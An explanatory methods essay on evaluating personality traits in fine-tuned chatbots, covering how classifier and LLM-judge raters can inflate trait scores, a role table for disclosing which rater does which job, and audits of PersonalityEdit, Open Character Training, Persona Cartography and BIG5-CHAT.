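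The same study allows a rough estimate of how much of a rater's score can be bias. Extraversion predictions from consecutive six-month periods correlated at 0.72, so about 72 per cent of the variance recurs in new text by the same person. This is T and B together in S = T + B + E. If the questionnaire measured extraversion perfectly, T would account for 18 per cent of the variance and B for 54, and the inflation share would be 75 per cent. If the questionnaire correlated with real extraversion at only 0.8, the share would still be about 62 per cent. These figures show that a score can be stable even when most of its variance doesn't come from the trait. They can't be carried over to a pipeline, because they describe differences between people, including differences in age and circumstances that don't exist among eight replies from one model.

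Newer language models seem to do better. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier trained on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model, of about 935,000 Reddit posts from PANDORA. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high example above a random low one, was 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 to 0.66 for a version that used only word and emotion features. Guessing would give 0.5.

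This result may not hold for people whose posts weren't in the training data. The dataset had about 600 posts from each of 1,568 users, with every post labelled with its author's scores. Maharjan and colleagues divided the posts into training and test sets, but they describe no step that kept all of an author's posts in one set. If they divided the posts at random, the classifier could do well by recognising each user's hobbies and favourite phrases. The abstract also gives correlations as high as 0.63, but these are between parts of the embeddings and word categories such as politics, not with self-reported personality.

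A chatbot's personality is better judged by the impression its replies make on readers than by a questionnaire. Deliberate extraversion in a model's replies may be much easier to detect than the faint traces of extraversion in a person's posts. A rater could therefore predict questionnaire scores poorly but still rate impressions well, though a developer who relies on that possibility needs separate evidence from human readers.

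### What LLM judges respond to

Maharjan and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate their test posts without training it on the labels. Its mean squared error was 45 per cent larger than that of the model trained on embeddings. Part of the difference may come from the prompt, which described the Reddit posts as answers to five questions. They also told GPT-4o to base its score on "themes, tone, and content", so a judge that follows the prompt will reward tone.

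*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to infer the Big Five from two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even when combined across models and time points, the ratings had correlations with self-reports of only 0.18 for neuroticism, 0.27 for extraversion and 0.31 for openness, the highest of the five. The two models agreed with each other far better, at 0.58 for neuroticism and 0.83 for extraversion. Both models also overestimated the users' extraversion.

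If the two models' errors were unrelated, each would have to correlate with the users' real extraversion at about 0.91 for the models to agree at 0.83. The poor match with self-reports would then mean that the ten-item questionnaire correlated with real extraversion at only about 0.3, which would make it nearly useless. More probably, both models respond to the same cues in the posts, and those cues differ from whatever makes people call themselves extraverted. The models may share a stereotype of extraverts, or they may accurately detect how people present themselves on Facebook. Either way, agreement between judges from two companies is weak evidence that they measure the trait.

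Explicit self-description is a special problem because it is usually good evidence of what a person is like. According to *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures*, text in which people answer direct questions about their state of mind matches rating scales much better than social media text does. A rater can therefore reasonably give weight to "I love meeting new people" when a person writes it, but a fine-tuned model can learn to produce that sentence without changing what it suggests or asks.

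Some indirect evidence suggests that style can raise a judge's trait score. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) amplified the output of three attention heads, small components inside a language model. These heads mainly affect style and have little effect on factual content, yet amplifying them substantially raised the scores that GPT-4.1-mini gave the model's replies for traits including "humorous" and "passionate". Being passionate is partly a matter of style, so the higher scores may have been right. Roe and colleagues' "lucky" model is a clearer case, because GPT-4o-mini gave its strings of emojis close to the top score.

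Researchers have often found that LLM judges favour longer answers when grading general quality rather than traits. Length may well affect trait scores too, since a longer reply has room for more signs of a trait. For extraversion, it is hard to say how much length should matter, because talkativeness is part of the trait. Li and colleagues' finding that judges favour students trained on the judges' own data also comes from general tasks. Both findings are reasons to test a trait judge, but a developer can't use either to calculate how much to subtract from her result.

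### One reply in three versions

The following replies are invented, and the scores below them are illustrative guesses. A user tells a chatbot that she has a free Saturday and asks for ideas. Each reply has about 30 words.

- Extraversion in the choice: "You could ask your neighbours to share a picnic in the park. If five or six come, there will be enough for a game of cricket, and you will learn their names."
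- Extraversion in adjectives: "I'm an outgoing, sociable and energetic assistant, and I love being around people. For Saturday, you could read a book in the garden or sort out the kitchen cupboards."
- Extraversion in tone alone: "Ooh, a free Saturday!!! Amazing!! You could read a book in the garden, or finally sort out those kitchen cupboards! It's going to feel SO good! Enjoy every single minute!!!"

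| Version | Classifier trained on social media posts | LLM judge with an extraversion rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Middling: a social plan, but few typical words and a flat tone | Middling to high, depending on how much the plan counts |
| Adjectives | Middling: "love" raises the score and "book" lowers it | High, because the adjectives repeat the rubric |
| Tone | High, because of "!!!" and "amazing" | High, because the reply sounds enthusiastic |

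Only the picnic reply would get the user out among other people. If a developer kept the replies that such a rater scored highest, her training data would fill with exclamation marks and self-praise. Whether that is a failure depends on what she wants to claim. An enthusiastic tone is a fair part of what people mean by an extraverted chatbot, but the reply with the adjectives is harder to defend because its suggestions contradict its description of itself.

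### Five tests for surface features

The developer whose average score rose from 52 to 81 can run five tests on the replies to her 200 test prompts, starting with the one that takes the least work. The results here are again invented.

She first fits a regression that predicts the rater's score for each of the old model's replies from its length and its number of exclamation marks, emojis, positive words and trait adjectives. Then she puts the new model's counts into the same regression. If it predicts a rise of 20 points, these counts alone predict most of her 29-point gain. That is a warning sign but not proof that the gain is spurious, because a more outgoing model might well use more exclamation marks. A predicted rise of 3 points would be reassuring, but only about the features she counted.

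Next she removes self-descriptions and trait adjectives such as "outgoing" from both models' replies and rescores them. As a control, she removes the same number of random words from fresh copies and rescores those too. If the gain shrinks sharply without the trait words but remains after the random removal, that suggests the rater is rewarding the words themselves.

Saeteros and colleagues found this pattern in posts from a forum about the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire of doubtful validity that sorts people into 16 types. Forum members often mention their own type, and much of the classifier's apparent skill came from these mentions. When the researchers masked labels such as "INTJ", which made up 1.6 per cent of the words, and retrained the classifier, its AUC for introversion against extraversion fell from 0.739 to 0.596. When they masked the same share of random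 words instead, the AUC was 0.729.

Their experiment replaced each label with a marker for an unknown word, and in a separate analysis of word use, that marker was the strongest sign of extraversion. The developer can avoid this problem by rewording the sentence instead of leaving a visible gap.

For the flat-tone test, she has another language model rewrite every reply in plain, even prose that keeps all the suggestions, questions and facts. She includes the old model's replies too, because the rewriting model's own style could shift the scores. She then reads a sample to check that the content survived. If the gap between old and new shrinks from 29 points to 5, the rater was responding mostly to tone. If it stays near 25, tone explains little of the gain.

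To match lengths, she compares old and new replies to the same prompt only when their lengths differ by less than 10 per cent. If too few pairs qualify, she can ask both models for answers of about 80 words. Cutting long replies short works less well, because it can remove the question to the user that an outgoing reply may end with. A gain that mostly disappears among matched pairs suggests that the rater rewards length. For extraversion, she should report the gain with and without matching, since a talkative model will naturally write more.

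The last test is to score labelled text from another genre. A classifier trained on Essays, for example, can score Reddit posts from PANDORA, and an AUC close to 0.5 means that what it learned does not carry over to Reddit. *PsychAdapter*, which presents a method for generating text at a chosen trait level, shows why this happens. Its text for disagreeable people was coarse when the model had learned from tweets but polite when it had learned from blogs. A classifier that learned from tweets to treat swearing as disagreeable would miss disagreeable bloggers who write politely. Park and colleagues warn that their rater may not work even on other Facebook text, and the classifier used for Big5Chat had problems outside its own genre. A classifier that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable on chatbot replies, which differ from essays, tweets and Reddit posts.

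A rater can pass all five tests and still have a bias that nobody thought to look for, such as the preferences that were transmitted through lists of numbers in Kim and Choi's experiments.

### Why a highly accurate rater can still mislead

A very accurate rater has less bias for the model to learn, though it may still have some. If its scores correlate with the trait at 0.9, at most 19 per cent of their variance comes from anything else. Under the assumptions of the variance formula, that is also the upper limit on the inflation share.

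That protection weakens after selection. The correlation of 0.9 applies to ordinary text, but selection keeps only texts with similar, high scores, and within that group the score is a much poorer guide to the trait. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a rater with an overall correlation of 0.9 has a correlation of about 0.65 among the top 10 per cent of texts. A rater that starts at 0.42, like the Facebook rater for extraversion, drops to about 0.19.

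Fine-tuning can produce text unlike the text used to test the rater's accuracy. In ordinary posts, people who write "!!!" are often writing about a party, so a rater can be accurate without distinguishing the punctuation from sociability. A tuned model may put "!!!" in a reply about tax forms, where the punctuation is no longer a reliable sign of sociability. Umbrela, which rates search results, likewise agreed less with people after Dietz and colleagues used it to re-sort the results.

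High accuracy can also come from the test data. The Myers-Briggs forum classifier correctly identified introversion or extraversion 83 per cent of the time, while the Essays classifiers were right only 59 to 64 per cent of the time. But one type was much more common than the other on the forum, which makes guessing easier, and many members had written their type in their posts. Neither advantage exists when the classifier scores a chatbot. Before reusing an accurate rater, a developer should measure its accuracy again on the tuned model's highest-scoring replies, because those scores are the most likely to reflect the rater's bias instead of the trait.

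## Recording which rater does which job in a pipeline

Readers need to know which rater did which job to tell whether an evaluation is circular. Papers tend to scatter this information. The prompt that generated the data may be in an appendix, the filter under quality control, and the final judge under metrics. A role table puts it all in one place, with one row for each job and columns describing the rater that did it. A developer can fill in most of the table before generating any data, when it is still easy to replace a rater.

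### Six places where a rater can enter

A rater can affect the published result at six points in a pipeline:

1. Source labels: a person, a questionnaire or a model gave the texts in an existing corpus their trait levels.
2. Generation prompt: a model writes training examples from a description of the trait.
3. Filtering: a rater decides which examples to keep.
4. Pair ranking: a rater decides which of two answers DPO will treat as the preferred one.
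5. Checkpoint choice: the developer compares several saved versions of the model and keeps the best.
6. Final scoring: a rater produces the published numbers.

The generation prompt is easy to overlook because it contains no scores. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the DPO pairs from definitions of the high and low end of each trait. Its prompt said the dataset was for "detecting [TRAIT] in text", and a model given that instruction will probably make the trait obvious. An LLM judge then scored answers to questionnaire statements with a rubric that also favoured open statements of the trait, giving the top mark to phrases such as "I am definitely talkative".

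Checkpoint choice can inflate a score even when the training data are clean. Suppose the developer saves ten equally extraverted checkpoints whose average scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Scoring the top-scoring checkpoint again on new prompts removes that error, but not rater bias. Choosing between training settings, random seeds or whole runs can inflate the score in the same way, so those choices belong in this row too.

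For each job a rater does, the developer records the rater's model, version, rubric, training corpus and the origin of its labels. The version matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a set of documentation questions for people who use LLM judges, criticises studies that name "ChatGPT" as the judge without giving a version. The developer should copy the rubric word for word. She traces the labels back to a person, a questionnaire or an instruction to a model.

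She then compares the final rater with the rater in each of the other rows and writes down the closest overlap, using the numbers from the earlier list: 1 for the same rater, 2 for the same model under a different prompt, 3 for the same labelled corpus and 4 for labels from the same earlier model. If the raters share a rubric, she adds an R beside the number, or writes R alone if they have no other overlap.

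A model that wrote training examples counts as having selected them. If a paper omits a detail, the entry is "not stated", and a cautious reader assumes the closest overlap the text allows. An evaluation with two final raters needs two overlap columns, since one may be independent when the other isn't.

### PersonalityEdit, an early benchmark

*Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PersonalityEdit, a benchmark for methods that change how a model expresses opinions. In each test, the edited model gives its opinion of a topic, such as the band Coldplay, and its answer should show extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. GPT-4 wrote example opinions on 2,000 topics for all three traits.

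People inspected the texts for the first 200 topics and kept the better ones. The researchers used these to train a classifier based on the language model RoBERTa-Base, then used it to filter the texts that GPT-4 wrote afterwards. A RoBERTa-Base classifier also supplied two of the final metrics. One was accuracy, the share of edited opinions that it assigned to the target trait. The other measured how far its prediction moved towards the target from the original opinion to the edited one. For a third metric, GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how well each opinion matched a list of adjectives such as "nervous" and "irritable", and the researchers subtracted the original opinion's rating from the edited one's.

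| Job | Who or what did it | Overlap with the RoBERTa metrics | Overlap with the GPT-4 metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | The trait named in the prompt to GPT-4 | 3: the classifier learned from these labels | None found |
| Generation prompt | GPT-4, with words for the trait and its components | 4: the classifier's training text came from GPT-4 | 2 |
| Filtering, first 200 topics | People, with lists of components and adjectives | 3: the classifier learned from their selection | Possibly R: both used trait adjectives |
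| Filtering, later topics | RoBERTa-Base classifier | 1 or 3 | None found |
| Pair ranking | No rater named | – | – |
| Checkpoint choice | No rater named | – | – |

The entry is "1 or 3" because the paper is ambiguous. Mao and colleagues write in their description of the data that the classifier did both the automatic filtering and the final evaluation. In their description of the metrics, they say they trained a RoBERTa-Base classifier on the benchmark's texts and don't mention the filter. They may have used one classifier throughout, or trained a second one on the full dataset after the first had filtered it. A second classifier would have learned mostly from texts that the first had approved, so the final rater is not independent of the filter in either case.

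Only a method that uses the filtered texts can acquire the filter's bias. MEND, which learns to turn an example into a change in the model's weights, was trained on these texts. Its accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was 29.8 per cent, slightly below guessing among three traits, so this result shows little sign of inflation.

The comparison between IKE and PROMPT, two methods that leave the weights unchanged, is more suspicious. IKE puts examples in the prompt, while PROMPT only gives instructions. The classifier scored IKE higher on all four models where both ran, by 3.5 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4 also rated IKE higher on the two smallest models, but it rated PROMPT higher on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the two methods nearly equal on the largest model. If IKE's examples came from the filtered dataset, the classifier may have favored outputs that resembled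 it. Four comparisons can't establish this, and GPT-4 isn't an independent check because it wrote the examples.

### How a later paper took over the metrics

Later studies can reuse a benchmark's raters. Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, reused PersonalityEdit's topics, RoBERTa classifier and GPT-4 adjective score. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer of a language model to tell the three personalities apart. As the model generated each word, they pushed its activations across the classifiers' boundaries towards the target trait.

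This method needs no example answers in the desired personality, so it never trains the model on the texts that RoBERTa filtered. The paper's two baselines, IKE and MEND, rely on such examples, so any inflation from the filter should help them. On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the new method had a success rate of 44.3 per cent when scored by RoBERTa, against 32.7 for IKE and 30.3 for MEND. The use of RoBERTa to both filter the data and score the models therefore gives little reason to doubt that ranking.

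The same experiments show another weakness in the metric. Ju and colleagues prompted each model to show one trait and tried to edit it towards another, in six combinations. With MEND on the Llama 2 chat model, the classifier counted 97 and 94 per cent of edits as successful in the two combinations that targeted extraversion, and none in the other four. GPT-4's ratings for the target trait fell slightly on average. Most likely, MEND produced much the same text whatever the target, and the classifier labelled nearly all of it extraverted. A three-way classifier must assign one of its labels even to broken text, and Mao and colleagues had already found that MEND could stop this model from writing fluently.

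An entry that reads only "RoBERTa classifier, as in PersonalityEdit" would leave out all this. For a borrowed metric, the table should show the original training texts, labels and possible answers, and whether the new team reused the trained classifier or trained its own.

### Open Character Training

Maiya and colleagues trained models to adopt 11 characters, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving. GLM 4.5 Air both wrote the preferred answers for DPO and served as the judge, so the main overlap is a 2. But the overlap differs across the paper's evaluations.

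One of the evaluations uses no LLM judge. The researchers fine-tuned a ModernBERT classifier to predict which of the 11 characters had written a reply, then told the models to stop role-playing and checked whether the classifier could still identify each character. ModernBERT had no part in choosing the models' training data, but it was trained on ordinary replies from the same models it later scored, labelled with the intended character. It could therefore learn any habit that set a character apart. If the sarcastic model began every reply with "Newsflash", for example, the classifier would identify it easily. High accuracy is good evidence that a character is distinctive and survives the instruction to drop it, which is what the researchers wanted to test, but not that a reader would call the character sarcastic.

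The overlap is closer in the coherence test, because GLM 4.5 Air chose the more coherent of two replies and had also written the answers that the trained models learned from. With Llama 3.1 8B, the fully trained models won 89.2 per cent of comparisons against the original model with a character prompt. Llama wrote the prompted replies without training on GLM's answers, so the judge may have favoured the trained models because their style was closer to its own.

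The comparison with partly trained models is harder to explain that way. These models learned from GLM's answers but skipped the last stage, in which a model trains on 12,000 texts it wrote about itself or in conversation with itself. If GLM simply favoured its own style, they should have done at least as well as the fully trained models, but the fully trained models won between 75 and 88 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the starting model. Giving the whole paper a single 2 in a table would imply that the two comparisons are equally doubtful.

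The last overlap is in the constitutions, the lists of about ten first-person statements that describe each character. The researchers wrote them by hand and refined them after testing early models. They also recommend using one of their own evaluations, with GLM as the judge, to guide the wording. Anyone who follows that advice lets the final rater influence the instructions for the training data. The table should record this under checkpoint choice, with the number of revisions.

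### Persona Cartography

*Persona Cartography* (2026) adapts the same training method to the Big Five. For each trait, the researchers trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights), one to strengthen the trait and one to weaken it. They measured the results with multiple-choice questions and with an LLM judge that they had calibrated against a human-validated panel.

They also changed which model writes the rejected answers. In the original method, the teacher model writes the preferred answer and the student writes the rejected one, so DPO trains the student towards every difference between them, including the teacher's general style. In the new version the teacher writes both, so its general style should largely cancel out, leaving mainly what it changes to show more or less of a trait. They made the change because it separated the traits better, but it should also reduce the advantage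 that a judge related to the teacher would give the trained model. It would not remove a stereotype that the teacher and judge share, such as extraverts using exclamation marks.

The multiple-choice test, TRAIT, provides a real second measurement because a program reads the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options. No rater scores the model's prose, so lively punctuation can't raise the result. But TRAIT still overlaps with the training in how the traits are defined. The training instructions tell the model that it is high or low in a Big Five trait, and part of the training teaches it to describe itself accordingly. TRAIT then measures how the model describes itself on the same five traits, so it gets at least a possible R. A gain on both the judge's score and TRAIT is hard to attribute to surface wording alone, but the model may have learned to describe itself as extraverted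 more thoroughly than it learned to act that way.

The researchers also replaced the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, with DeepSeek-V3.2 and found that the adapters behaved much the same. Switching to an unrelated teacher while keeping the same judge can test whether the judge favours related models, by showing whether the gain shrinks. But they tested the new adapters only on TRAIT and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The result is evidence that the questionnaire gain doesn't depend on one teacher, but it doesn't test the LLM judge for favouritism.

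The control adapter may be the most useful idea to copy. It was trained in the same way as the trait adapters, but with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits, and its behaviour still changed. In a test of how often the model apologises when a user wrongly objects, the control had almost as large an effect as the adapter for high agreeableness. Reporting a model's gain over such a control, as well as over the starting model, removes much of the effect that the training method has regardless of trait. This requires one more training run. Bias tied to the trait will remain, because the control never learned that trait.

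### Reuse and separation in two recent pipelines

Shi and colleagues used PersonaArena, a role-play framework, both to select the data and to score the model, so it gets a 1 for reuse. Their two outside benchmarks get their own columns.

Cho and colleagues separated the roles. To rank the candidate replies for their training pairs, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rated each one for naturalness and estimated its Big Five profile. A candidate's reward was

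naturalness − λ × (distance between the estimated and the target profile)

with λ set to 1. Three other models, GPT-5-mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the finished dialogues, and 59 crowd workers judged a smaller set.

The models that graded the dialogues did not help rank the pairs, but the table would still record one overlap between the questionnaires used for training and testing. The researchers trained on two questionnaires and held out two others, the BFI-2 and the ten-item TIPI. The BFI-2 extends the BFI, which they had used in training, so the TIPI is the cleaner test.

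The human results suggest that switching to a different judge model may not be enough. On Llama-3-8B, the three LLM judges rated the tuned model's dialogues more natural than those from simple prompting (43.0 against 39.4 out of 100), but people rated them less natural (67.8 against 74.4). Both groups identified the speaker with the higher level of the target trait more often in the tuned model's dialogues than in the prompted ones. The human study covered only 50 dialogues, so the reversal on naturalness may be chance. It would also be expected if LLMs share ideas about natural dialogue that people don't hold, since naturalness was one of the two qualities the rater used to select the data.

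### Repairs and their costs

| Overlap | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1: same rater | Select with a different rater | A second rater that works |
| 2: same model, different prompts | Change the model in one of the jobs | A new prompt and a new check of the scores |
| 3: same labelled corpus | Train one rater on another corpus, or use an LLM judge | Labelled text is scarce |
| 4: labels from one earlier model | Replace one set with labels from people | Human labour |
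| R: shared rubric | Ask someone who hasn't seen the rubric to write another from the trait's definition | The two scores may differ in meaning |
| Final rater chose the checkpoint | Choose with the selecting rater, on separate prompts | A lower published score, perhaps |

The easiest repair is to choose the grading rater before generating any data. The developer records its model, version, rubric, test prompts and number of runs per reply in a dated note. If she chooses the rater after training, she can try several and keep the one that shows the largest gain, which is another form of selection. Choosing early means she can't switch to a better rater halfway through without saying so. She also risks losing the rater if its provider withdraws it, so a model with downloadable weights is safer.

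Next she needs to decide which of her two raters selects the data and which grades the models. In the running example, selection requires 8,000 scores and grading only 400 (200 replies from each model), so an expensive rater costs a twentieth as much when it grades. Accuracy is usually another reason to grade with the stronger rater. The real gain is smaller when the weaker rater selects, but she can trust her measurement of it more. Swapping the raters may produce a better model, but it leaves her with poorer evidence of the improvement. A company that cares more about the chatbot than about the published figure might reasonably swap them.

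Two raters trained on separate halves of the same labelled corpus can still share a bias. If a researcher trains one classifier on half of the Essays corpus and a second on the rest, their chance errors will differ, but both classifiers can learn the same bias because writers in both halves wrote about college.

Keeping the final rater out of checkpoint selection takes discipline more than money. The developer compares checkpoints with the rater that filtered the data, or by how well they predict held-out training examples, and runs the final rater once on the chosen checkpoint. If she looks at the final score and then trains again, she has used that rater for selection and has to record a 1. Choosing the checkpoint with the rater that filtered the data pushes the model further towards that rater's bias. An independent final rater won't reward that bias, so it won't inflate the published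 gain, but it may still make the model worse.

Using different raters for selection and grading also leaves the scores of her training data and her model on different scales. She can make them comparable by scoring a sample of the training replies with the grading rater after she has settled on the final model, when the scores can no longer affect any decision about training.

Readers of a finished paper may be able to rescore its models with a different rater. Maiya and colleagues published their models and training data, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the coherence comparison with a judge other than GLM. If a paper releases nothing, readers can only lower their confidence in the scores with the closest overlaps.

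### The completed table as a disclosure

*LLJ Cards* already covers most of what belongs in the role table. Its 45 questions, on five cards, are about the judge's context, criteria, prototyping, final set-up and evaluation. One is whether the judge works on data, training or evaluation, and others are about the model's version and access date, the prompt's structure, and the results of any tuning. Chehbouni and colleagues developed the cards around text summarisation, safety alignment and data labelling, but these questions apply equally well to personality.

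None of the questions asks whether the judge in one job overlaps with a rater in another. A developer could complete one card for the filter and another for the final judge, answer everything truthfully, and leave the reader to notice that both name the same model. The overlap column fills that gap. Here is the table for the developer's pipeline after she has separated the jobs, with invented details:

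| Job | Rater and version | Rubric or training corpus | Origin of labels | Overlap with final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Questionnaire | Essays corpus | Writers' own answers | None found |
| Generation prompt | Starting model, no trait instruction | 1,000 everyday prompts | None | None found |
| Filtering | Extraversion classifier, version 2 | Essays corpus | Writers' own answers | None found |
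| Pair ranking | Not used | – | – | – |
| Checkpoint choice | Extraversion classifier, version 2; five checkpoints, 100 separate prompts | Essays corpus | Writers' own answers | None found |
| Final scoring | LLM judge from an unrelated developer, downloaded weights; fixed before data generation, one run | Separate rubric, printed in full | No labelled text for this task | – |

"None found" is more accurate than "none" because the makers of the LLM judge may not have published its pretraining data, which could include the Essays corpus. A note under the table should explain this.

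The main text needs only a sentence or two: "An extraversion classifier selected the training replies and the checkpoint. A different model, which we chose before generating the data and ran once, produced the scores." *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* discloses its filter about as briefly, and also reports testing how much the results depend on the filter's settings.

The disclosure should also include the raters the developer tried and dropped. *LLJ Cards* includes questions about which models and prompts the user tested, whether the criteria changed during tuning, and when the tuning stopped. If the developer tried four judges on replies from an early fine-tuned model and kept the one that showed the clearest gain, the table should list all four with their scores.

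## A worked audit of BIG5-CHAT and the source of its trait labels

BIG5-CHAT is a set of 100,000 short dialogues for training language models to show a high or low level of one Big Five trait. It is a useful case to audit because the overlap between training data and grader is moderate, and because people and the classifier both judged some of the same kinds of text.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) wanted the training data for *BIG5-CHAT* to be based on how people with different personalities write. Earlier researchers had often prompted a model with descriptions such as "You are the life of the party" and then tested it with the questionnaire the descriptions came from.

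### From Facebook posts to dialogues

BIG5-CHAT starts with 846,304 Facebook posts from the PsychGenerator dataset, in which every post has five trait scores. For each trait, the researchers split the posts into three equal groups by score and called the top group high and the bottom group low. They then fine-tuned five copies of Llama 3 8B, one per trait, to complete a post given its first five words and an instruction such as "Openness high".

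These five models, the generators, were poor at conversation. Their output included fragments such as "rusted root at the lilac festival". The researchers therefore used them to steer a larger model, Llama 3 70B, while it wrote. At each step both models give every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and the method adds the two:

combined logit = logit of the large model + 0.5 × logit of the generator

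This is equivalent to multiplying the large model's probability for each word by the square root of the generator's. Suppose the large model gives "book" 30 per cent and "party" 20 per cent, while the high-extraversion generator gives them 10 and 40 per cent. The products are 0.095 for "book" and 0.126 for "party". The method always picks the word with the highest product, so it writes "party", although the large model alone would have written "book".

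The situations came from SODA, a collection of everyday dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues kept one speaker's line from each of 10,000 dialogues and generated ten replies to it, one high and one low for each of the five traits. In one dialogue, a friend asks whether the other speaker feels better after some trouble. In the high-extraversion reply, the speaker suggests a celebratory drink, and in the low-extraversion reply, they would rather go back to their room and rest.

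BIG5-CHAT fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and 70B on its dialogues with SFT and with DPO. For DPO, the preferred reply showed the target level of the trait and the rejected reply showed the opposite level.

### One corpus for the generators and the grader

The grading rater was a RoBERTa-Large classifier that predicts all five trait scores from a text. The researchers trained it on the same Facebook posts as the generators, with the same train-test split.

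The generators and the classifier share a corpus of labeled posts, the third of the four degrees of overlap, so any systematic error in the labels can pass into both. This is not the reuse of one filter, since the paper describes no step in which the classifier scored the 100,000 dialogues and removed the weak ones, and the classifier did not decide which reply DPO would prefer.

| Job | Who or what did it | Overlap with the classifier | Overlap with the questionnaires |
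|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels | Trait scores supplied with the Facebook posts | 3 | None found |
| Generation | Five generators trained on the posts, steering Llama 3 70B | 3 | None found |
| Training prompt | The name of the trait and its level | None found | Possibly R: the questionnaires measure the named traits |
| Filtering | No rater named | – | – |
| Pair ranking | The intended trait level | 3, through the generators | – |
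| Checkpoint choice | No rater named | – | – |

The researchers did select data one step earlier, when they took the top and bottom thirds of the posts by trait score. Whatever produced those scores was the rater that selected the data for the generators, so it matters a good deal whether the scores came from a questionnaire or from another text model.

### The classifier's figures

The classifier was right on 93.8 per cent of the posts in its own test split. Li and colleagues then used it to check whether the generators' posts showed the intended trait level, and compared those posts with ones from ordinary prompted models. All the methods worked from the same 1,000 test posts.

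In the completion task, GPT-4o-mini, like the generators, received the first five words of a real post and had to finish it in a way that expressed a given trait level. In the free-writing task, a model summarised the topic of a real post and then wrote a new post on that topic. Free writing is easier because the first five words of a real post may already suggest a personality that doesn't match the assigned trait level.

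| Texts scored (% correct) | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts, test split | 93.7 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Generators | 82.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, completing posts | 64.0 | 59.5 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, writing freely | 65.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 78.5 |
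| Llama 3 8B, writing freely | 66.0 | 73.0 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 78.2 |

The generators beat GPT-4o-mini by 21.2 points at completing posts. Of the comparisons, this one is the most likely to be inflated, because the generators had trained on hundreds of thousands of these posts while GPT-4o-mini had seen one example in its prompt. The generators may have scored higher partly because their completions resembled the classifier's training data.

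The generators' lead over free writing shrinks to 1.9 points, which could easily be due to chance with 1,000 posts per method. That lead comes entirely from openness. On the other four traits together, GPT-4o-mini averaged 81.9 per cent and the generators 79.9.

All these figures describe Facebook-style posts, not the 100,000 dialogues, although the paper presents the figures as evidence of the dataset's quality.

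### What human readers preferred

Two graduate students who knew the Big Five also compared the generators' posts with posts from the prompted models, without knowing which system had written which. For each pair, they chose the post that better expressed the intended trait level or called a draw. They judged 200 pairs for each comparison.

In a separate study, two graduate students compared 200 of the finished dialogue replies with replies from Llama 3 70B, which was prompted with the trait and level but not steered by a generator. They judged the replies for both realism and the trait. The table gives the average of the two readers' choices in each study and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

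| Comparison | Li and colleagues' text wins | Draw | Loses | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators against completion | 79.25% | 2.00% | 18.75% | 0.41 |
| Generators against free writing | 66.50% | 19.25% | 14.25% | 0.61 |
| Steered against prompted dialogue, trait | 50.30% | 39.80% | 10.00% | 0.50 |
| Steered against prompted dialogue, realism | 47.80% | 42.30% | 10.00% | 0.55 |

The classifier's accuracies can be converted into rough win rates by assuming that a post showing the intended level beats one that doesn't, that every other pair is a draw, and that success on one post is independent of success on the other. On these assumptions, the generators should win 33 per cent of pairs against completion and lose 12 per cent, which is 74 per cent of the decided pairs. Against GPT-4o-mini's free writing, they should win 17 per cent and lose 15 per cent, or 53 per cent of the decided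 pairs.

The students chose the generators in 81 per cent of decided pairs against completion and 82 per cent against free writing. They favoured the generators over free writing much more clearly than the classifier did, whereas one would expect the opposite if the shared corpus had inflated the generators' scores in that comparison. So an overlap between training data and grader need not exaggerate every comparison.

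The disagreement has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4o-mini may have written about worry and kindness so plainly that the classifier scored it high on neuroticism and agreeableness, while the students found the posts flat. Or the students may have preferred posts that sounded like a real person, even though the question was only about the trait. If so, their votes overstate how much better the generators expressed personality. Li and colleagues advise caution because the readers were not psychological experts, and a kappa of 0.41 means the two students often disagreed about which completion to choose.

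### The test on student essays

Li and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on the Essays corpus, where the labels come from questionnaires the writers filled in themselves. A new classifier trained only on essays was right 50 to 60 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on both the essays and Facebook posts did no better on the essays than the original classifier.

The paper also reports 54 to 58 per cent accuracy on the Facebook test set in this experiment. That is hard to reconcile with the 93.8 per cent figure, and "Facebook" may be a mistake for "essay".

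BIG5-CHAT attributes the poor results to the difference between the long, introspective essays and the casual posts, which are often only fragments. It concludes that the essays are unsuitable for classification with RoBERTa and that they reveal little about how well its classifier generalises.

The first half of that conclusion is reasonable. The range of 50 to 60 per cent came from a classifier trained on essays, so it doesn't measure how badly the Facebook classifier transfers. Saeteros and colleagues did only slightly better with similar models on the same corpus. Even a classifier trained on essays nearly fails this test, so the test cannot separate a good Facebook classifier from a bad one.

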